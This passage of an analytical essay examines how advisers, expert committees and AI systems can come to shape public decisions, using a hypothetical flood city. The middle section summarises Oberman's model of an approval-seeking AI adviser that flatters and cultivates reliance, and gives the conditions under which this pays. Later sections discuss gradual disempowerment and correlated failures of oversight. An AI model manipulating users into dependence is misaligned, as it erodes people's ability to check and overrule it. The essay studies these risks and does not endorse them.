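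None of these experiments compared experts with anyone else. Students who knew some economics did better together than alone, and a group of councillors or residents might improve in the same way. The researchers also gave every player the same goal and a score for reaching it. In the flood city, seven engineers could improve their forecast by discussing it, but the experiments don't show that discussion would help them choose better between the harbour and the poorer district.

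### How well experts forecast

A committee's decisions depend on its forecasts, and experts' forecasts about politics and economics have a poor record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He typically asked them how likely something was to stay the same, increase or decrease, and later compared their answers with what happened.

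The average expert did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most of the experts.

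Some experts consistently predicted better than others, but neither their degrees nor their access to secret information explained why. Tetlock described the difference using an old distinction between hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explained everything with a single theory and were very confident, while foxes drew on several theories, looked for evidence against their own view and changed their minds more easily. The foxes were clearly more accurate, especially over long periods, though even they did not match the best statistical models. Experts whom journalists often consulted tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, perhaps because confident stories work better on television.

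Tetlock studied individuals who answered questions about wars, elections and economies, and most of them had never had to track their accuracy before. A drainage engineer learns every winter whether last year's forecast was right, so there is reason to expect more accurate forecasts from her. Still, a city choosing its flood committee would do better to ask candidates for past forecasts and check them than to pick the best-known names. The success of simple statistical rules also makes it hard to justify giving experts the final say over an AI on the grounds that they forecast better.

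### British scientists without a stated aim

In the spring of 2020, British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science" on Covid-19. Their main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a changing group of researchers and officials led by the government's chief scientific adviser and England's chief medical officer. SAGE could estimate how closing schools or pubs would affect the spread of the virus, but it had no power to close them.

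The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025. It found that SAGE had provided high-quality advice at great speed, but that ministers had limited its usefulness by not stating their aims clearly. They might have aimed to suppress the virus, to keep hospitals from overflowing or to minimise total harm, including harm to schooling and jobs. Each aim would have justified different measures. SAGE could forecast infections under each measure, but it did not advise on the economy, and it had no authority to decide how many months of school were worth losing to prevent a given number of deaths.

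The slogan therefore hid a choice that only ministers could make. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that it had become a millstone for the scientists. It made them appear responsible for political decisions, including some that went against their advice. In September 2020, SAGE put a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", at the top of its list of measures to consider immediately. The government chose milder restrictions, and England went into a second national lockdown in November. The Treasury had also subsidised restaurant meals that August without first asking the chief scientific advisers how this would affect infections.

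The scientists also made mistakes. The idea that people would soon tire of restrictions encouraged delay in March 2020, but the inquiry found that it had no basis in behavioural science. The inquiry's earlier report, from July 2024, concluded that the advisers who had prepared Britain for a pandemic suffered from groupthink and had too little freedom to disagree. They had planned mainly for influenza. The inquiry later recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly, so that they would no longer come mostly from existing networks.

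According to modelling that the inquiry accepted, locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. This figure depends on how people would have behaved if lockdown had come earlier, so it is much less certain than the finding about aims, for which the inquiry had documents and witnesses. Responsibility for the deaths also can't be divided neatly between scientists who advised too cautiously and ministers who acted too slowly. An advisory committee lets each side blame the other. A flood council that "follows the model" without first telling its engineers how much risk it will accept would create the same confusion about who is responsible.

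### The American vaccine committee

British ministers sometimes ignored their scientists but kept them. In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and chose new ones. The committee recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, cited what he described as the members' financial ties to the drug industry.

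He was accusing the committee of capture, which occurs when a body comes to serve the interests it should keep in check. This is a real danger for expert committees, since the people who know most about vaccines have often worked with the companies that make them. But a minister who can replace every member at once can also capture a committee, much faster than an industry can.

The new members changed the committee's advice. In September 2025, they voted to leave Covid-19 vaccination to individual decisions instead of recommending it broadly. In December, they ended the recommendation that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, leaving the decision to parents and a doctor if the mother tested negative for the virus. In January 2026, the CDC itself cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children.

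The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and stopped the CDC's cuts. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), a Reuters report, he found that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. The administration appealed only the block on the appointees. When an appeals court heard the case on 6 October, its chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them.

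One of those appointees, Retsef Levi, asked how a judge could assess anyone's qualifications to advise on vaccines. He was speaking to tdefender, the newsletter of a group that has tried to join the lawsuit (*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, 2026). The question is fair and recalls Estlund's doubt that reasonable people can agree on who is wise. A court can more easily check whether a minister followed the rules for choosing members than whether the members are right. For instance, it can check whether he looked for different points of view or for any experience with vaccines.

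The vaccine committee, ACIP, has not met since December 2025. The consequences became clear in August 2026, when the drug regulator approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Most private health plans must pay in full for vaccines that ACIP recommends, but without a vote they don't have to cover this one, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Medicare, the public insurance for older people, pays for it because Congress required flu vaccine coverage by law, but people between 50 and 64 may have to pay for it themselves. In some states, pharmacists are not allowed to give a vaccine that the committee has not recommended. If the committee does not vote on the new vaccine by the end of 2026, insurers could be free to refuse to cover it until at least January 2029, according to a Guardian report summarised in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations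 stalled after ACIP changes blocked*.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) only advises, but lawmakers have tied so many rules to its votes that there are legal effects when it doesn't vote. A city that automatically tied its pumps or building permits to an AI's advice would run a similar risk if a court order or a fault took the AI out of service.

Others have partly filled the gap. Physician groups wrote guidance on autumn vaccines, and the main association of health insurers promised to keep paying until the end of 2027 for all the vaccines that ACIP recommends. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers to* (tdefender) reports that fourteen state attorneys general sued the federal government in February 2026 and that New York joined them in the autumn. As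 a result, a patient's access to a vaccine depends more on her state, age and employer than it did before.

At the end of October 2026, the CDC asked for nominations for new members. The next meeting is planned for February 2027, according to *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* by Jaxen, a newsletter writer who opposes the court's order.

### Who may dismiss the experts

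The president's new power to dismiss officials who make decisions is more surprising than Kennedy's power to dismiss advisers. In March 2025, Donald Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A 1914 law allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The White House gave the two commissioners none of these reasons, telling them only that their service did not fit the administration's priorities.

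On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful and the limit unconstitutional. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that if the president can remove the officials who use his power, they answer to him and he answers to the people. This is the argument from accountability in legal form. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling turns a duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

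More than two dozen other agencies have similar protections, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026). The court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its history. On the same day, it ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor Trump had tried to remove, could stay in office while lower courts heard her case.

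Congress can therefore still create expert bodies, but it can no longer protect most of their members from being fired over an unpopular decision. That weakens the argument from commitment wherever it relies on secure terms, and it would probably affect an American version of Blinder's tax authority. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the only exception left from the 1935 case covers an agency that exercises no executive power, so Congress might be able to give members of a committee that only advises more protection than members of one that decides. The ruling concerns federal officials, so a state could still give the members of a city's flood committee secure terms under its own law.

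### An Irish assembly between experts and voters

Ireland used experts differently when it reconsidered its ban on abortion. In 1983, voters had approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. For decades, few politicians wanted to revisit it. In 2016, parliament passed the question to a citizens' assembly of 99 members, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. A polling company had selected the members to resemble the population in age, sex, class and region.

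The members met over five weekends. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists explained the medical facts and the law, and answered questions. Campaigners from both sides made their cases, and women described their own experiences. The experts had no vote. They could tell the members what a doctor may do when a pregnancy endangers a woman's health, but the members had to decide how much that risk should count.

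In April 2017, 87% of the members voted against keeping the amendment as it stood. 57% wanted to replace it with a clause allowing parliament to legislate on abortion, and 64% recommended that abortion be available for any reason, most of them with a time limit. Many politicians had expected something more cautious. After a parliamentary committee had examined the proposals, the government held a referendum on changing the constitution on 25 May 2018. Turnout was 64%, and 66.4% voted in favour. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

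The assembly and the voters came to similar conclusions, but this does not show that the assembly persuaded anyone, because polls had already found broad support for a more liberal law. The assembly may have shown politicians that ordinary people could discuss the subject calmly and would accept more change than their representatives had dared to propose.

A later assembly, which recommended changing what the constitution says about women, care and the family, had less success. In March 2024 the government put two amendments to a vote, with wording that differed in part from the assembly's. About 68% of voters rejected one and about 74% rejected the other. The public had the final say in practice, since it refused proposals that had passed through an assembly, the government and parliament.

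This procedure suits the questions that Tucker would keep away from expert committees. In the flood city, an assembly of residents could question the engineers and rerun the AI's comparison with different weights before recommending which district to protect first. The council or the voters would then decide. But an assembly would be slow at setting a pump schedule, and its recommendations depend on who chooses its experts and writes its questions.

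### Committees and the problems they are given

Nobody assigned these committees to their problems at random, so their records can make experts look better or worse than they are. Countries that already disliked inflation were more likely to make their central banks independent, which makes the banks look better than they are. SAGE met because there was an emergency, so judging it by the deaths that occurred while it was advising would make it look worse than it was. Irish politicians consulted an assembly on abortion when public opinion was already moving, and might not have done so a generation earlier.

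The cases also lack the most important comparison for deciding who should have the final say, which is how the same decision would have turned out with someone else in charge. We can't observe what would have happened in Britain in 2020 if SAGE had had the power to impose a lockdown. ACIP's troubles are little evidence of whether experts or politicians choose vaccines better, but they do show that a minister can replace an entire committee within days and that repairing the damage can take more than a year. A city can learn from a single case that something can go wrong, but not how often it will.

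Blinder and Morgan controlled who decided alone and who decided in a group, so their small experiments are more convincing than decades of inflation figures on the narrow question of how groups compare with individuals. A country with 200 flood districts whose walls need regular repair could run a similar trial outside the laboratory. It could give independent committees the repair budgets of 100 districts chosen by lot and leave the rest to elected councils, with the same forecasts and the same money for both. After ten years, inspectors who did not know which districts had a committee could compare the walls. The trial would need a standard that everyone accepted in advance, so it could test the case for delegating maintenance but not the case for delegating the choice of whom to protect.

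## How an adviser can come to decide without any formal power

The American vaccine committee has influence because lawmakers tied other rules to its advice, but an adviser can also gain power without any such rule. In a process called displacement, an adviser comes to determine decisions that other people formally make. This may start when the adviser chooses which options to present or how to describe them, and it goes further if people stop checking the advice, forget how to check it or feel they have no time to.

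### Choosing what people vote on

Whoever writes the question on a ballot can influence the result, even if everyone votes freely. In 1978, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of how large this influence can be. A proposer offers voters one figure for public spending, which they can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending stays at its current level.

Suppose the flood city now spends 100 million euros on flood protection. Residents disagree about the right amount, and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal. The median voter, who is in the middle when residents are ranked by the amount they want, would spend 500 million, and the proposer would spend 1,000 million.

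The median voter wants to spend 500 million, and the city currently spends 100 million. A proposal of 1,000 million fails because it is further from her figure than current spending is. A proposal of 900 million is exactly as far from it as current spending, so anything slightly lower wins. At 890 million, for example, the halfway point between the proposal and current spending is 495 million, and the majority who want more than that vote yes. The city then spends 390 million more than its median voter wants, although the voters kept the vote and nobody lied to them.

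If the median voter wants spending of *m* and current spending is a lower amount *q*, the proposer can get spending of up to 2*m* − *q* approved.

| Current spending (million euros) | Limit for a take-it-or-leave-it plan | Result with free amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 900 | 500 |
| 300 | 700 | 500 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |

The proposer can demand more when voters have more to fear from rejecting the proposal. A city that has just lost its walls in a storm, for example, would find it hard to refuse an expensive plan.

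The last column shows what happens if anyone may propose a different figure before the final vote. Suppose someone moves to replace 900 million with 500 million. Everyone who wants less than 700 million, the halfway point, supports the change, and they are again a majority. No further amendment can pass. Only people who want more than 550 million would support a move to 600 million, and only those who want less than 450 million would support a move to 400 million. The result is 500 million whatever figure the proposer started with.

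This works because the voters disagree only about a single number. Flood plans also differ in where the walls go, and majorities may then prefer plan A to plan B, B to C and C to A. No plan then beats all the others, and the order of the votes can determine the winner. A right to amend is also of little use without a plan to propose. If the AI is the city's only source of forecasts, a councillor who wants to spend 500 million has to ask the AI how to spend it.

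An AI has no department to enlarge, but it will still rank plans much as the proposer in the model does if its objective function counts the damage that a plan prevents and ignores the cost. A shortlist of five plans that each cost between 850 and 890 million would give the council a real choice but leave out every plan near the figure that the median voter wants.

### Describing the options

*Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, an essay by Sorota, cites a Pew Research Center study that found people open far fewer links when Google puts an AI summary above its search results. Sorota argues that this habit is dangerous because people who accept the first answer also accept the algorithm's selection of what is important.

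The same can happen with a flood report. One version might open with the fact that the harbour plan prevents 50% more damage than its rival, and another with the fact that it protects fewer than half as many people. A councillor who reads only the first page will think she is deciding about money in the first case and about people in the second.

Framing can also make control of the agenda more powerful, because voters compare a plan with what they believe will happen without it. If the report persuades the median voter that the old walls are worthless and that the present 100 million buys nothing, the limit in the table rises from 900 million to 1,000 million, even if the report doesn't exaggerate the new plan's benefits. But if the walls really are failing, voters need that information. The city therefore can't tell honest advice from manipulation just by how far the advice moved the vote.

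In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) distinguish helping people deliberate from deciding for them. They want AI to summarise and sort thousands of contributions without drawing conclusions on anyone's behalf. This aim is sensible, but Lazar and Manuali's concerns about AI summaries suggest that even sorting comments can hide an objection that fits none of the categories.

### Reliance that grows with use

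Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that a person can ignore any single piece of advice from an adviser who has no power to act, but may lose that ability over a long relationship. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she cannot find the way alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

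His model has two equations. The first describes what happens next:

*x*ₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − *ε*ₜ) *T*₀(· | *x*ₜ) + *ε*ₜ *D*(· | *x*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the situation in round *t*, *m*ₜ is the adviser's message, and ~ means that the next situation is drawn at random from the mixture on the right. *T*₀ gives the likely results if the person does what she would have done anyway, and *D* gives them if she follows the message. The important quantity is her reliance, *ε*ₜ, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0.3, she follows the advice three times out of ten.

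The second equation describes how reliance changes:

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*) *ε*ₜ + *η*(*m*ₜ)(1 − *ε*ₜ)

Reliance fades at the rate *δ*, and *η* measures how strongly a message builds it. The factor (1 − *ε*ₜ) is how much further reliance can grow. If *η* is 0.01 and nothing fades, reliance rises from zero to 1% after one such message and to 1.99% after two.

Oberman then assumes that the adviser's reward is the person's approval. In each round it can answer as helpfully as possible, or it can cultivate reliance with a message that is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Cultivating reduces approval by *c* in that round. But people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer more highly, so reliance adds *α* × *ε* to approval in every later round. Cultivation is an investment, and whether it pays depends on how much the adviser's reward counts the future.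 The discount factor *γ* is the weight of the next round's approval relative to this round's. Cultivating pays if *γ* is above the patience threshold

*γ** = *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*)).

In Oberman's numerical example, *α* is 1, *c* is 0.1, *η* is 0.01 and reliance does not fade. The threshold is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91, so an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 is above it. This adviser loses 0.1 now by sending one cultivating message, but the message adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. Those discounted gains total 0.19 if the relationship never ends.

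If a reset wipes out reliance at the end of each session, a cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session can benefit the adviser in only the 14 rounds that follow. After discounting, the total benefit is 0.097, which is less than the adviser loses by sending the message, so its best policy is never to cultivate. In a 16-round session, the benefit rises to 0.102, which is enough to make cultivation part of the best policy.

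The example shows where the incentive begins, not where the harm becomes serious. In the 16-round session, only a message in the first round is worth sending, so reliance reaches 1% before the reset. By Oberman's formulas, the same adviser without resets would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds and stop once it had passed 47%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the adviser would continue until reliance was about 90%.

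Oberman chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them. His model covers one person and an adviser that seeks approval. The person either follows the advice or does what she would have done without it, whereas a good councillor might use the advice to think of a better plan. A council also has many members, permanent staff and elections, so extending the result to a council is an inference. For example, an election may replace the councillors who trusted the AI most, while the officials who prepare the council's papers stay for decades.

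One lesson seems likely to carry over. If reliance adds nothing to the adviser's reward, *α* is zero and the incentive to cultivate disappears. A city should therefore pay for accurate forecasts and be wary of renewing the AI's contract based on how satisfied councillors are.

### What caps and resets limit

Oberman compares three ways to make an adviser safe.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
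|---|---|---|
| A check before launch | Reliance on the first day | How reliance grows afterwards |
| A cap on reliance that the adviser cannot move | How much control the person can lose while the cap holds | The results of past advice, and usually the incentive to cultivate |
| A memory reset after short sessions | The incentive to cultivate | The trust that she brings to each session, and the results of past advice |

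The check before launch tests whether each message would change the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance on the adviser allows. By definition, no message can, so the check never detects a problem, even as her reliance grows.

A cap works better, but it has to be low. The person's guaranteed results can fall by at most the cap divided by (1 − *γ*)². If *γ* is 0.95, a cap of 1% limits the loss to a fifth of the maximum achievable result. With a cap of 5%, the limit equals the whole maximum, so it guarantees nothing, though the actual loss may be much smaller. A city could imitate a cap by deciding a fixed share of questions without the AI. But Oberman points out that the people who enforce an institution's cap may themselves use AI and could come to see the cap as a nuisance.

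Short sessions remove an AI adviser's reason to make people rely on it, but a person who trusts it completely from the start will still follow bad advice in the first round. Resets also erase the memory that makes an assistant useful. Neither safeguard can undo what has already been done on the AI's advice, such as demolishing a street.

A person can lose control to an adviser even if the adviser does no harm. Oberman considers an adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person gets everything she wants, but at 90% reliance she could secure only a tenth of it if the advice began to go against her wishes. The example quantifies Sparrow's point that pets are still pets even when their owners are kind.

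### Skills that nobody practises

Oberman's equations hold the person's own ability constant, though he acknowledges that it declines with disuse and that neither a cap nor a reset prevents this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the same concern to institutions. Institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck have good reason to bypass it. Each time they do, they become less able to exercise it, until people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to challenge a decision.

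Suppose that three engineers in the flood city check every AI forecast and find one serious error in two years. As each engineer retires, the council leaves the post empty, which reasonably saves money. Twelve years later the council still has the legal right to reject a forecast, but nobody on its staff can produce another one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that the decline can start before an AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect machines to take over hydrology, fewer of them will study it, and the shortage of engineers will give cities another reason to automate.

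Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few engineers could still design a wall with a slide rule, and they don't need to. But the city must still be able to notice a bad forecast and carry on without the AI. These arguments cannot establish how quickly public offices lose those abilities, which is an empirical question.

### Pressure to decide quickly

People who know how to check advice may still not do it, because someone else will act first. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that failing to adopt a superior military system may look irresponsible to those in charge of national security, but that as such systems take over, operations become too complex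 for people to supervise. The paper therefore proposes that countries insist on their adversaries keeping humans in control. A country takes less risk by slowing down together with its rivals than by slowing down alone.

An AI adviser can end up making the decision when people have too little time to question its advice. During a storm, pump operators have minutes to act and may have to follow the AI. A decision about a flood wall that will stand for eighty years can wait another month, but funding rules can still create time pressure. For instance, if a national fund pays for flood protection on a first-come, first-served basis, a city that approves the AI's plan in three days gets the money, while a neighbour still holding hearings when the fund runs out gets none. The government could remove this pressure by giving every city the same closing date.

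### When a state needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues place these routes within a broader argument about why institutions respond to people. People influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less need to consider what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

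Elections might go on as before, and politicians would still formally make the decisions. But they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. Reviewing the advice might require more AI. Growing reliance on AI would also weaken the usual remedies, because companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could spend the money on influencing public opinion and regulation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI seizing power, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

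This argument needs a stronger assumption than the others, namely that AI replaces most human labour. A council could come to rely on an AI adviser even in an otherwise ordinary economy. As long as the flood city depends on its residents for taxes and staff, it has a reason to listen to them, even if it follows every AI forecast.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people lose influence to AI leave out how societies respond. They include feedback that makes each loss of influence worse but none that slows it down, and they describe a society sliding towards disaster without organised opposition. He finds this unrealistic because people interpret new technologies, quarrel over them and form movements for and against them. He thinks conflict could begin well before the most advanced AI arrives, because people expect it to arrive.

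Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* defends this answer against specialists who each expect a different part of society to fix the problem. States can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but if all of them depend less on people, each is less able to correct the others. This explains how opposition could fail, but it does not show that opposition would be absent or too late. When Kennedy replaced the American vaccine committee, doctors, courts and state governments resisted within months. It is less certain that people would fight as hard over a gradual change with no obvious culprit.

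Other critics question what people would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that they might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. A discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* raises the possibility of everyone having an AI that faithfully represents them. Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough, because the companies and governments that use them may have their own goals.

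*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to restore their influence. By this standard, a city that could switch the AI off tomorrow may be safer than one that could not, even if the first follows the AI in 95 decisions out of 100 and the second in only 60.

### An existing habit of deference

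Sorota thinks democracies are already used to handing over decisions, because citizens vote every few years and leave the rest to politicians, regulators and experts. Under this "paradigm of deference", as he calls it, people learn to leave even moral questions to specialists, and AI fits easily into the specialist's role. An office with a backlog adopts an algorithm because the algorithm looks objective. Its recommendations become the default and then the rule. Officials who could override them seldom do, partly because the office discourages it and partly because they have forgotten how.

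By this argument, displacement may meet little resistance at first, since residents who never see a flood forecast won't notice who wrote it. But the habit of deference is weaker than Sorota's description suggests. Politicians can dismiss or ignore their experts, as happened with the vaccine committee and SAGE, and Sorota himself links distant decision-making to resentment and populism. Deference to an AI could therefore end in a sudden revolt that throws out good forecasts along with bad ones. A city without engineers would then have nothing to replace those forecasts with.

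He also argues that explanations alone won't help, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". People need a way to challenge it.

### Checks that fail together

Even if residents defer, the council, auditors and courts might still catch bad advice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that such checks would remain separate. He starts with three parts of accountability: people should be able to see an institution's reasoning, the institution should have to justify itself, and someone should be able to penalise it. A central bank can be weak on one and strong on the others. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and eventually appoint someone else.

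This kind of oversight depends on the overseers being able to judge the bank's work for themselves. If an AI is so much more capable than its overseers that they can't judge its work, they can't understand its reasons, test its justifications or tell when it deserves a penalty.

Suppose that a council, an auditor and a court each have a 70% chance of catching a serious error in a flood forecast. If they work independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three rely on the same engineer to explain the forecast, and she misses 30% of errors, they all miss it 30% of the time, even though the city still formally has three checks.

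Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI with real authority, a very different system from a flood adviser. But he expects the same pattern wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than their tools for understanding it. He also describes how the adviser's role could expand. Legislators who see it perform well give it more to do, and a crisis pushes it beyond a mandate whose limits were never clear. A council might first use the adviser for flood forecasts, then for building permits because they affect drainage, and then for the housing plan because it depends on the permits.

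One objection to Rost is that he tests AI by standards from democratic theory that any incomprehensible ruler would fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so the test doesn't reject everything. That is fair, but it doesn't prove that legitimacy always requires public understanding. A more practical answer is that some failures remain visible to everyone. Residents can see that their homes have flooded without understanding the forecast, though they can't see what would have happened under another plan.

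### Better ways to give advice

The simplest proposal is to ask the AI for several options instead of one. In the Romer-Rosenthal model, the number of options matters less than their range. Five plans that each cost about 880 million give the council little more choice than a single plan would. If the council instead asks for the best plan at 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 million, any median voter whose preferred figure lies in that range will be within 100 million of a plan. The council should therefore set the range itself. It also needs the right to see any plan that the AI dropped and why. This remedy is easy to adopt and deals directly with agenda-setting, but it does little for a council that always picks the first plan on the list.

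Rival advisers can correct each other's omissions. If one AI proposes 890 million, a second can win the vote by proposing 500 million, and the first has to move closer to the middle to compete. This works best if the rivals have different aims, such as when one looks for savings and another argues for the poorer district. Rost similarly suggests that several systems with different objectives could check one another. Rivals that learned from the same data offer little extra protection, and Enríquez and colleagues point out that people tend to treat related sources as independent and become overconfident.

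Competition may not reduce reliance either. Oberman compares cultivation to the way firms win customers with low prices and later charge more to those who find it hard to leave. Two advisers competing for the councillors' approval might both flatter them. When the advisers disagree, someone at city hall still has to be able to judge between them.

A third remedy is for people to form a judgement before they see the advice. Before opening the AI's report, each councillor would write down how much to spend, how to weigh property against people and, if she already knows the plans, which one she prefers. This gives her practice in making judgements and makes it harder to adopt the AI's values without noticing. The city can also get a rough measure of reliance by tracking how often the council switches to the AI's view after initially disagreeing with it. If the council switches in 18 of 20 such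 decisions, the rate is 90%, and the city can see whether it rises from year to year. A high rate doesn't prove there is a problem, because the AI may have been right all 18 times.

Asking councillors to write down their views before they read the report takes time, and busy councillors may write anything to get to it. They also can't prefer a plan that nobody has shown them. The method works better for setting weights than for judging the engineering, because councillors don't need a forecast to decide how much a neighbourhood matters to them. Only experiments can establish how far it would protect them from over-reliance or persuasion, because that depends on how people behave when they receive the advice.

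None of the three remedies ensures that anyone can still make a flood forecast without the AI. To preserve that ability, the city could have its own engineers prepare one plan in ten from scratch and compare it with the AI's. This would cost money every year and usually look like a waste, because in most years the AI's plan would be at least as good. The money for it, like the money for wall repairs, is therefore safer in a budget that the council cannot cut in a single vote.

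## What experiments show about people who decide with AI advice

When the flood council keeps the final say, the result depends on what the councillors do with the AI's advice. They may follow it when it is wrong, ignore it when it is right, or use it to decide better than they or the AI could alone. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this. Most use tasks with a right answer, such as a diagnosis, and measure how well people do. Others study groups whose members want different things. Researchers can't mark these groups' decisions right or wrong, so they ask whether people prefer them, agree with them or accept them.

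### Teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a council advised by AI would.

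Teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Hedges' *g*, the usual measure of such differences, divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. The teams' advantage over people alone was 0.64, and their shortfall against the better of the two was 0.23. On a test where individual scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, AI help would add 6.4 points to a person's score, but the team would still score 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

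The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people working with the AI 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

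The flood city's councillors are choosing among five fixed plans, and the AI probably forecasts floods better than they do. Teams performed worst under these conditions. Councillors may have more to add while a plan is still being written, for instance by noticing that a pumping station could share a site with a school.

### Experiments with newer AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier review. Even with these newer systems, teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 but still fell short of the better of the two, the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

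The second figure is less certain than the first. It rests on only 171 results because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The three authors themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes.

Unlike the first review, the update found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and that people gained more from advice that came with an explanation. These are only correlations, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. But if dividing the work does help, the city would do better to have the AI make the forecasts and the council set the weights than to have each pick a plan and then compare the two.

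People who get advice from AI can perform worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. It reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who used it gained little from its greater accuracy.

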